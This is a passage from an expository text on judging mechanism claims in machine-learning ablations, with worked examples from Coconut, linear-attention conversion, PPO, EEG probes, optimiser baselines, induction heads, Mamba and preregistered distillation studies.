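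Jin and colleagues also found signs that Coconut solves many graph problems without following the path. They edited 405 ProsQA problems by changing a link so that the other option became correct. As the curriculum moved through its second and third stages, accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, but the share of those correct answers that switched to the other option after the edit fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. When they delayed the move to fully latent reasoning, the fall came later, which is good evidence that the curriculum caused it. A model with pause tokens could also use this kind of shortcut, which may be why the control did so well.

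Other post-hoc tests fit this account. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models. This often changed 10 to 20 percent or more of the answers on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions on MMLU, also a multiple-choice test. The accuracy of a Coconut model based on Llama 3 8B went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent, while swapping written steps the same way cut accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues had trained their models on logic puzzles, so the models may never have learned to produce thoughts that are useful for MMLU.

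Judging by the retrained control, the feedback accounts for some of the gain on open-ended arithmetic. On ProsQA, nearly all of the gain comes from the rest of the training recipe, most likely the curriculum. A retrained pause-as-thought control on the two-option version of GSM8K would show whether this difference is due to the subject or the answer format.

### Converting a Transformer to linear attention

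In Coconut, the curriculum received too little credit. When researchers convert an existing model to a design that needs less computation, what the new model inherits from the original can be overlooked in the same way. Linear attention, for example, needs less computation than ordinary attention on long texts, but training a new model from scratch costs a lot. Researchers therefore often take a trained Transformer, replace its attention with linear attention, and train it briefly to recover its performance. Some conversions need only about 0.02 percent of the original training data.

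When the model processes a token with query q, the two kinds of attention give an earlier token i, with key kᵢ, the following weights:

Ordinary attention: exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Linear attention: φ(q) · φ(kᵢ) / Σ φ(q) · φ(kⱼ)

Here d is the length of the key, the sums run over all earlier tokens, and φ is a small learned function. In the linear version, φ(q) is a factor in every term, so the layer can keep two running sums, one of φ(kⱼ) and one of φ(kⱼ) times the token's value, without reprocessing the earlier tokens.

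The original model is the teacher in a stage called attention transfer. Researchers run ordinary and linear attention on the same text and train φ so that the linear version matches the ordinary one's attention weights or output. They then fine-tune the model on ordinary text.

Linear attention rarely recovers all of the original model's accuracy, so LoLCATs, a popular method, adds a sliding window. Ordinary attention handles the most recent tokens, and linear attention handles everything before them. The hybrid keeps most of the original's accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that linear attention has replaced the rest of the original attention.

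Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* by switching off each part. They converted two models themselves, with a window of 64 tokens, and also tested a Llama 3.1 model that the inventors of LoLCATs released. The scores are averages over six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33 percent.

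| Active parts | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Released Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| No attention | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

Switching off linear attention slightly improved the score in two of the three models and lowered it by 1.5 points in the third, Llama 3 8B. Linear attention alone did no better than no attention. The hybrids got almost all their accuracy from the window, which uses the same kind of attention as the original model and inherits its weights.

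This was hard to notice because a benchmark made of short sentences, such as WinoGrande, cannot show whether linear attention works. Some of the conversions in the study scored exactly the same on WinoGrande as the original model, with or without linear attention, probably because the whole question fits inside the window and leaves the linear part no text to process.

### Why the linear part learned so little

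Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to how LoLCATs uses the teacher's signal. It compares the original's output with the combined output of the window and the linear part. The window already gets much of that output right, so training does little to make the linear part a good substitute by itself.

To test this, they repeated the transfer stage on Mistral with three different targets, skipped the fine-tuning, and measured linear attention alone. When φ had learned to match the original's attention weights, the average score was 46.94. When the linear part had learned to match the original's full output without a window, it was 47.23. With the combined target it was 35.41, barely above the 34.40 for no attention. The architecture and the teacher were the same each time, so the target made the difference. The Llama results support this explanation less, because linear attention alone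 learned little under any target. Its best average was 38.22 for Llama 3 and 35.45 for Llama 3.1.

The researchers proposed three remedies:

- **Adding the window at test time.** They train the linear part alone to match the original's attention weights, and switch on the window only when they use the model.
- **HedgeCATs.** They begin with the same transfer, then fine-tune the window and the linear part together for a short time.
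- **Scheduled sliding-window dropout.** During fine-tuning they randomly switch off the window, 90 percent of the time in the first pass through the data, 75 percent in the second and 50 percent after that, so that the model has to use the linear part.

| Conversion | Mistral, both parts | Mistral, window only | Llama 3, both parts | Llama 3, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.48 | 65.56 | 67.55 | 66.08 |
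| Window added at test time | 66.02 | 61.66 | 67.91 | 61.83 |
| HedgeCATs, one pass | 65.85 | 65.09 | 68.99 | 66.02 |
| Scheduled dropout, five passes | 66.30 | 64.04 | 68.58 | 64.65 |

All three remedies scored higher than LoLCATs, and with each of them the model now does worse without linear attention. But the results depend on the training schedule. With HedgeCATs, longer fine-tuning made Llama 3 rely more on the window again. Switching off linear attention lowered its score by 3.0 points after one pass, but by only 1.7 after five. Mistral averaged only 61.42 under a different dropout schedule, which widened the window from 4 to 64 tokens.

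A part can also contribute despite being useless alone, as in Llama 3.1. After the transfer stage, the model's linear attention scored 34.82 by itself, close to guessing. With the window added, the model scored 68.71, compared with 62.57 for the window alone. Some of that 6-point difference may be an artefact, because the hybrid takes half its attention output from each part, so turning one off also changes the strength of the signal that later layers receive.

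Switching off the linear part in the Mistral model with the window added at test time lowered its score by 4.4 points, but that model had never been trained to rely on the window alone. The LoLCATs conversion had, in effect, been trained that way, so its window-only score of 65.56 is a better baseline for measuring what a working linear part adds. The three remedies beat that baseline by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on Mistral, which could be seed noise, since the researchers used the same random seed for every run and report no repeats. On Llama 3 the gain is 1.8 to 2.9 points.

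A cleaner control would leave out linear attention from the start. Researchers would convert the same original model using window attention alone, give it the same teacher and fine-tuning, and compare it with the hybrid over several seeds. They would also need questions whose answers depend on text far outside the window, where linear attention is supposed to help.

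## Did the gain come from implementation details or an untuned baseline?

A baseline can lose to a new method because of smaller differences than a missing teacher or curriculum. While a team develops its method, it also improves the code around it by rescaling the inputs, choosing better starting weights and lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. Each change helps a little, and the paper mentions it in an appendix or not at all. The baseline often comes from an older paper and has none of these changes. It also tends to get less tuning, because the team may run it only once, with its published settings.

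A retrained ablation can inherit the same bias. Suppose the memory team tries three learning rates, with enough seeds to make noise negligible.

| Learning rate | With the module | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.0005 | 71.6 | 71.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.0002 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 1.2 |

The team picked 0.0010 because it suits the full design. If it trains the smaller network at the same rate, the module appears to add 2.0 points. If each design uses its own best rate, the module adds 0.3:

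Gain at the full design's settings = 72.0 − 70.0 = 2.0

Gain with each design at its best = 72.0 − 71.7 = 0.3

Apart from seed noise, reusing the full design's settings for an ablated network can only inflate the component's measured gain, because the ablated network can't score higher with those settings than with its own best ones. To avoid this, the team has to tune each ablated variant separately, with as many tries as the full design had, and then retrain the best configurations with new seeds.

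### Why PPO's clipping got the credit

The best-known case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A simulated robot might earn a reward for walking forwards. The agent's policy is a network that gives the probability of each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. An update that changes the policy too much can make performance collapse, because the agent collected its data with the old policy.

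Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, puts an explicit limit on how far each update can move the policy, but the calculation is complicated. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simpler method, PPO. It maximises the average of this quantity over the agent's recent actions:

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually about 0.2. If A is 1 and ε is 0.2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 raises the quantity from 1 to 1.2. Raising r further doesn't change the quantity, so its gradient no longer pushes r up.

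PPO beat TRPO and other methods on almost all the simulated robotics tasks in the original paper, and clipping got the credit. In the paper's ablation, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The averages cover seven tasks with three seeds each, and one task with a very low score pulled the unclipped average below zero. But Schulman and colleagues tuned only the clipping range ε and the settings of a penalty they tested as an alternative to clipping. The unclipped version had neither, so they did not tune it.

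### Nine details in the code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine changes that the paper had barely described or had left out. The corresponding TRPO code had none of them:

- It divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, and clips extreme rewards.
- It normalises the agent's observations, and clips extreme ones.
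- It starts the networks from specially scaled weights and uses a particular activation function, tanh.
- It gradually lowers the learning rate on some tasks, which researchers call annealing.
- It caps the size of the gradient.
- It clips the updates of a second network, which predicts future rewards.

The researchers first trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four details: reward scaling, initial weights, annealing, and clipping of the second network. They used two tasks and five seeds, and searched for the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initial weights and annealing each had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three.

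They then tested both algorithms with and without the details. PPO-M is PPO without the details, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. A fifth version, PPO-NoClip, keeps the details but removes the clipping from PPO's policy update. Each score is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Policy update | Details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipped | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
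| PPO-M | Clipped | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | TRPO | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO-NoClip | Unclipped | Yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

The main effect of the details, averaged over the two algorithms, is 408 points on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid. The main effect of using PPO instead of TRPO is 93, 73 and −68 points on the same tasks. Adding the details to TRPO closed about half of its gap to PPO on Walker2d and 90 percent of it on Hopper. On Humanoid, it raised TRPO's score well above PPO's. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details produced most of PPO's improvement over TRPO.

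They also wrote that the choice of algorithm did not seem to matter significantly once the details were the same. That goes too far, because the 95 percent intervals for PPO and TRPO+ do not overlap on Walker2d and Humanoid. PPO was better on one task and TRPO+ on the other.

PPO-NoClip tests clipping more directly. It did about as well as PPO on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse on Walker2d. It came nowhere near the collapse reported in 2017, probably because of tuning. Its best learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, and a low learning rate, like clipping, keeps updates small. The comparison favoured PPO-NoClip, because the researchers searched for its best combination of implementation details but gave PPO the standard one, so clipping may really help on Walker2d.

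Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest values of r regularly exceeded the clipping limits. At the start of each update the two policies are identical, so r is 1 for every action and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can carry r past the limit. Clipping then removes the gradient that would push r further, but it doesn't pull r back. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and other details of the optimisation.

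### What later work found about PPO

Later in 2020, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues put more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots (*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*). They varied related settings together, at random, because settings such as the learning rate and batch size interact. They then compared six training objectives by the score each would reach after a search of about 20 configurations.

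PPO's objective did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When each objective had its own best settings, PPO still led on the two hardest tasks. PPO's objective can therefore beat several alternatives when all share the same code and search. This does not contradict Engstrom and colleagues, since TRPO was not among the six objectives.

Some details mattered as much as the earlier study had suggested. Starting the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised the Humanoid score by 66 percent, although papers rarely mention this choice. Clipping the updates of the second network, one of the nine details in the PPO code, lowered performance at every threshold tested. Successful code can therefore include a detail that hurts performance, as long as other details make up for it.

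### A gain of 36 points in seizure detection

Implementation details can also handicap the baseline. BIOT and CBraMod are networks pretrained on large collections of unlabelled EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. To detect seizures with such a network, researchers can freeze it and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its outputs. In 2026, Dani and Liebe proposed adapting the network's last block to unlabelled recordings from the target dataset before training the probe.

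On CHB-MIT, a public set of seizure recordings, they reported that ROC-AUC rose from 46.9 to 83.1 for BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod. ROC-AUC is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random seizure segment above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50.

In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) found two problems in the released code. First, the adaptation step loaded the pretrained weights only if the user set an option that none of the supplied configuration files set. By default, the adapted network therefore started from random weights, while the baseline used the pretrained ones. Second, for CBraMod only, the probe read the output of a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, with dropout still on.

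| Model | Reported gain | Gain after both corrections | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | +36.2 | −0.6 | −3.8 to +2.6 |
| CBraMod | +29.5 | +0.01 | −0.02 to +0.04 |

The intervals cover five seeds on the same two test patients. For BIOT, most of the original gain came from testing on those two patients. A probe on a completely random BIOT network scored about 90 on them, compared with 55 for a probe on the pretrained network. When Johny and Sankoorikal rotated through five groups of test patients, the random network's advantage disappeared. For CBraMod, the corrected probe raised the unadapted baseline to 92.0, above the score originally reported for the adapted model. The explanation for CBraMod is less certain, because the released code produced a gain of only about 6 points with its default settings, and no configuration reproduced all of the published scores.

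### Tuning the probe as well

After these corrections, BIOT still seemed to gain from adaptation in some settings, including on a second dataset, Siena. But every probe had trained for only ten passes at one fixed learning rate. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore kept the same frozen networks and tuned the probes for the adapted and unadapted versions equally, searching 30 combinations of settings with up to 500 passes.

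| Setting (BIOT) | Gain with the fixed probe recipe | Gain with tuned probes |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, rotating patients | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena, rotating patients | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena with filtered signals | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original patients, rescaled input | +8.8 | +0.6 |

With the fixed recipe, the unadapted network scored 51.3 on Siena, barely better than guessing. Tuning the probe raised its score to 73.6. Adapting BIOT to random noise instead of EEG recordings had also produced 7.6 points of the 9.2-point gain, so much of the apparent gain on Siena required no information from the recordings. Adaptation may simply have made the outputs easier for a briefly trained probe to use.

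Of 18 related comparisons of both models with tuned probes, 12 showed equivalence within 3 points and six were unresolved. With a margin of 1 point, only two showed equivalence, so small benefits remain possible. About 85 percent of the chosen probe settings were at the edge of the search range, which suggests that better settings lay outside it. In two of the BIOT settings, the researchers checked this with a classifier they could train to convergence, and again found no demonstrable improvement.

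### Faster optimisers and a slow baseline

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Most language models train with AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon treat each layer's weights as a matrix and even out the update across its directions. Papers measure the benefit as a speedup:

speedup = training tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimiser needs

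Many papers reported that a new optimiser sped up training by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that several of these papers had used a weak baseline, an AdamW recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, as large a speedup as many papers had claimed for a new optimiser.

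Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. The best settings differed a lot between optimisers. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value would have been unfair to one of them. None of the rivals was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Muon's speedup fell from about 1.3 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

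We can be less sure that the gain shrinks with model size than that the old baselines were weak. A full hyperparameter search at 1.2 billion parameters takes too much compute to repeat for every optimiser, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models and checked the result with a full search only for AdamW. They also adjusted AdamW's weight decay for model size, but for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate.

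Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that this kind of choice can matter a great deal. When they scaled both the learning rate and the weight decay with the width of the model, Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, it fell below 1.1 at the largest size. Speedups are this sensitive because loss falls very slowly as computation C grows, roughly as C^−0.05:

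relative change in computation ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05

A setting that makes the loss 2 percent worse therefore looks like a 40 percent drop in efficiency. Muon may have been the undertuned method for the larger models in the 2025 comparison.

Later results fit this reading. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) again measured a gain of about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A version that holds the size of each weight matrix constant, instead of using weight decay, gained 20 to 30 percent. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The paper set learning rates by a rule that matches the size of the two optimisers' updates, so Muon's lead is unlikely to come from extra tuning. But without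 a separate search for each optimiser, the size of the lead remains uncertain.

### When easy tuning is the benefit

Comparing methods after equal tuning can hide how well each one works without tuning, which matters to some users. A group that has the budget for only one training run needs a method that works the first time, and may not care that another method would do as well after 20. Schulman and colleagues named simplicity and success "without hyperparameter tuning" among their aims. Their ablation is poor evidence that PPO needs clipping to score well, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that clipping lets PPO work at learning rates at which the unclipped version would fail.

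Ease of tuning can be a paper's contribution if the paper says so and measures it. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 configurations each of Muon and AdamW on four small language and image tasks. They calculated how much worse the best of a few randomly chosen configurations would be than the best of all 23.

| Configurations tried | Average shortfall, AdamW | Average shortfall, Muon |
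|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon needed more tuning than AdamW to approach its own best result, but Qiu and colleagues call Muon the easiest to tune of the optimisers they tested. These findings need not conflict, because how far a method falls short of its best result depends on which configurations are tested. A method tested at many extreme learning rates will look harder to tune than one tested at few. Akhtar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of configurations do not mean equal coverage of the possible settings.

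The speed of the code also affects this comparison. After tuning, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. But Muon's update took more than half of the training time in the code used for these runs, and when the optimizers were compared at equal training time, AdamW was ahead for most of training on the language tasks. Faster code for Muon could reverse AdamW's lead without any change to the method.

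A user who picks one of the memory team's three learning rates at random gets 71.6 points on average with the module and 70.6 without it, an advantage of 1.0. The advantage is 0.3 for a user who tunes both designs. The team could report both figures to support a claim about how the module's benefit depends on tuning.

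## What does the evidence look like when the mechanism holds up?

Some mechanism claims pass these tests. Coconut's feedback helped with arithmetic even when compared with a control that had the same curriculum. The gap between the two kinds of ablation nearly disappears when layers compute their normalisation statistics at single positions, which fits Tian's account of normalisation. But beating one control rules out only the rival explanations that the control covers. A mechanism claim is more convincing if it also predicts where the gain will appear, where it will vanish, and what will happen when researchers supply the same process in another way.

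Suppose 40 percent of the memory team's test questions depend on earlier passages. If recall produces the 2-point gain, the module should add about 5 points on those questions and nothing on the others, since 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the module helps only by making the network larger, both groups of questions should probably benefit. The team could also use a search program to paste the relevant earlier passage into the plain network's input, which supplies recall without the module. If recall produces the gain, the plain network should then score about as well as the network with the module, and adding the module should help much less than before.

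### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that most of it comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and then "Harry" again, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Harry" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. This works even for repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the phrase.

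A standard model needs at least two layers to do this. An attention head compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token. In the first layer, a key contains no information about the preceding token, so the key for "Potter" is the same whether or not it followed "Harry". In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can copy information about each token into the next position. The second layer's key for "Potter" then includes "Harry" and matches the query from the second "Harry".

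Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In models with two or more layers, this rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training. (A loss lower by 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed at the same time. In one-layer models, neither change happened.

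The timing suggests a causal link, but anything else that requires two layers might form at the same moment. Removing induction heads from small models after training greatly reduced in-context learning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this shows only that the finished model needs the heads, not that their formation caused the ability to develop.

### Smeared keys

To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, and trained new models. In this "smeared key" design, each head blends a token's key with the key of the token before it:

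new key at position j = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. If s is close to 0, the position of "Potter" carries the key of "Harry", so the second "Harry" matches it directly. The models have 12 heads per layer. The change therefore adds 12 numbers to a one-layer model with tens of millions of parameters, so extra capacity can't plausibly explain any large effect.

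If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the abrupt improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If they are one of several major sources, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction. In-context learning formed in the one-layer model and formed earlier than usual in the two-layer model. The paper also mentions larger models, but it describes smeared-key versions of only these two sizes.

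The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning needs a second layer for some other reason, such as additional computation. But smeared keys allow slightly more than induction, because a head could also use the previous token's key for other purposes. A broken-mechanism control could instead blend in the key from two positions back. A head that searched for "Harry" would then attend one token too late and copy the wrong word. If a one-layer model with this change improved just as much, induction would not be the explanation.

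Olsson and colleagues describe no such control, and they trained each model only once. They rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute or take over later in training.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* found a similar jump in a more controlled setting, using sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the frequency of single symbols in the context, and then switched rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs. Success depended on the interaction between layers, as the induction account implies. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) developed a method that holds chosen internal signals at fixed values throughout training. This supplies part of a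 mechanism, so researchers can study how the other parts form.

Evidence from finished models is more mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from small models and tested how well the models then completed copied sequences. The damage was significant in three models but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did as much damage or more.

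The biggest qualification is that many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. In the larger models, induction heads mattered more for the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used.

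Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads, so a model might need induction heads during training even if it later stops relying on them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. They ignored the loss on every token that the model could predict by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. As a control, they trained another model while ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

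After 5,000 training steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, the control with 93.5 percent and the altered model with 13.3 percent. The altered model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens were ignored, not because it had less training signal. By the end of training, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads had at some point attended strongly to the right token in a repeated sequence, compared with one in the altered model.

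Few-shot learning still developed. On 34 tasks like the one with capital cities, the altered model averaged 19.5 percent and the normal model 20.6. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1 percent and the normal model 15.1, probably because the normal model sometimes copied a wrong answer from the examples. All of these scores are low. The altered model could also still copy to some extent, so the experiment weakened induction without removing it. The main comparison used one seed, but two more runs showed similar trends.

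Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying could not predict, and the normal model no longer showed a sudden jump. The smeared-key result still supports the claim that induction heads produce the jump Olsson and colleagues measured, but that jump mostly reflects copying. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) studied tasks where a model must infer a rule and found several phases of learning, with a different circuit in each.

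In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to supply induction by adding strings of 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 tokens again, to the training data. They added these strings often at first and then gradually less, while keeping total computation equal. In the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot scores did not consistently improve. They conclude that eliciting a mechanism does not by itself make the model's performance depend on it.

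Adding copied strings to the training data is a weaker test of induction than smearing the keys, because models with many layers form induction heads without help. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger peaks in induction activity, so its better results on some few-shot tasks don't show that extra induction is useless. The copied strings also replaced some of the natural text, and perplexity at that size was 14.9 with them and 14.1 without.

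### Input-dependent selection in Mamba

*Mamba* (2023) introduced a language model without attention that keeps a running summary of the text, called its state. For each token, it computes:

new state = exp(ΔA) × old state + B̄ × input

output = C × new state

The weight B̄ depends on Δ and B. Because A is negative, a large Δ erases most of the old state and a small one preserves it. B controls what enters the state, and C controls what the model reads from it. Earlier models of this kind, such as S4, used the same Δ, B and C for every token. Mamba calculates them from the input. The paper calls this selection and claims that it helps the model keep relevant tokens and ignore the rest.

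The claim predicts where a model without selection should fail. Earlier work had shown that such a model can copy tokens with fixed spacing, since it only has to keep track of time. If irrelevant tokens separate the ones to be copied at random intervals, the model has to respond to their content. The paper tested selective and fixed layers on this version of the task, called selective copying, in three kinds of block.

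| Block | Accuracy with a fixed layer (S4) | Accuracy with a selective layer |
|---|---|---|
| No gating | 18.3% | 97.0% |
| H3, with gating | 57.0% | 99.7% |
| Mamba, with gating | 56.4% | 99.8% |

This factorial design also tests other researchers' rival explanation that gating, which multiplies two signals together, already lets a model respond to content. Gating adds about 38 points without selection but less than 3 with it, and a model with selection but no gating reaches 97.0 percent.

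The next experiment trained language models with about 360 million parameters that differed in which quantities depended on the input. The figure for B and C together comes from a companion test that varied only Δ.

| Quantities that depend on the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

Making Δ selective gives the largest improvement of the three by itself, at 1.12, and the paper calls Δ the most important. But it adds only 0.41 when B and C are already selective, while making B and C selective adds 1.10 to a model with a selective Δ. Making all three selective gives the best score, which fits the paper's claim that they work better in combination. However, the joint improvement is 2.22, less than the 2.85 sum of their separate improvements, so they partly substitute for each other.

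Parameter count explains little of the improvement. The smallest selective version of Δ added about 0.2 million parameters to a model with 358.9 million and lowered perplexity from 9.12 to 8.97. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between seeds, but the gap of more than two points between full selection and none is unlikely to be noise.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from changing the size of the state. A larger state should help much more if the model can select what to store and retrieve than if it can't. Enlarging the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 with selective B and C, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 with fixed B and C. The two pairs of models had the same parameter counts, so a general benefit from a bigger state would not explain the difference.

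The paper also predicts that selection should help less, and may even hurt, on smooth, continuous signals such as audio, which suit fixed models. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a later analysis of Mamba-2, describes selection similarly, as a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and sets how much of the past state is kept. This clarifies how the layer works, but the evidence linking selection to the gain comes from the retrained comparisons.

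### Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

A result supports a mechanism to the extent that it would be surprising if the mechanism were absent:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the mechanism is real) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose the memory team sorts its questions into eight types and predicts that the module will help most with questions about distant passages. The team gives this result an 80 percent chance if recall is real. If it isn't, each type is equally likely to show the largest gain, so the chance is 12.5 percent. A correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds that recall is real by 6.4, which raises a 50 percent belief to about 86 percent.

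If the team instead looks at the results first and can invent a recall story for whichever type improved most, it will find a story whether or not recall is real. The ratio is then 1, and the team's belief should stay at 50 percent. A late explanation can still be right, and timing matters less when a theory allows only one outcome. But readers usually can't see how many other explanations the researchers would have accepted, and a prediction written beforehand limits which ones they can accept.

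In a preregistered ablation, researchers write down their predictions before the run. Saha Roy (2026) did this in *Characterize Then Distill*, which studies language models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital summaries. The paper's method, MISTILL, differs from ordinary distillation on a teacher's written reasoning only in that it also trains the student to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher when the teacher chooses a code.

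The aim was to concentrate each choice in a few heads that researchers can examine. To measure this, Saha Roy copied the outputs of a student's 40 most influential heads into its run on another patient's summary, and calculated how much of the original choice this restored. For choices between similar codes, the student Qwen3-4B had a recovery score of 0.788 before distillation, 0.839 after ordinary distillation and 0.872 after MISTILL. The table gives some of the ablations on that student. Each run repeated the distillation from the same pretrained model, not from random weights.

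| Change to MISTILL | Expectation for recovery | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise only the characters after a code's first letter | Keeps the gain | 0.864 | Yes |
| Supervise only the first letter | Loses the gain | 0.802 | Yes |
| Supervise 8 or 100 heads instead of 40 | No real difference | 0.881 and 0.875 | Yes |
| Supervise random heads at random positions | Below the untrained student | 0.863 | No |
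| Supervise all heads in the chosen layers equally | Below MISTILL, or level with it | 0.915 | No |

Another run removed the attention supervision and gave the same tokens extra weight in the ordinary loss. Recovery was 0.828, no better than after ordinary distillation, so the extra weight does not by itself explain the gain from attention supervision. The failed expectations count against the more specific claim that the student needs supervision of particular heads at particular positions. But supervising random heads at random positions gave no gain on a second student, SmolLM3-3B, so whether the choice of heads and positions matters may depend on the model.

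Saha Roy also repeated a control with random heads at the correct positions, using a new seed, and expected it to score within 0.01 of the first run. It scored 0.033 lower. The new seed had changed both the order of the training data and the choice of random heads, so Saha Roy fixed one set of heads and trained with two more seeds. The data order alone changed recovery by about 0.02, and the choice of heads by up to 0.058. The three MISTILL seeds all scored between 0.870 and 0.874. MISTILL beat the random-head runs by 0.026 overall, but one random set matched it, so a single run with that set would have suggested that the choice of heads made no difference.

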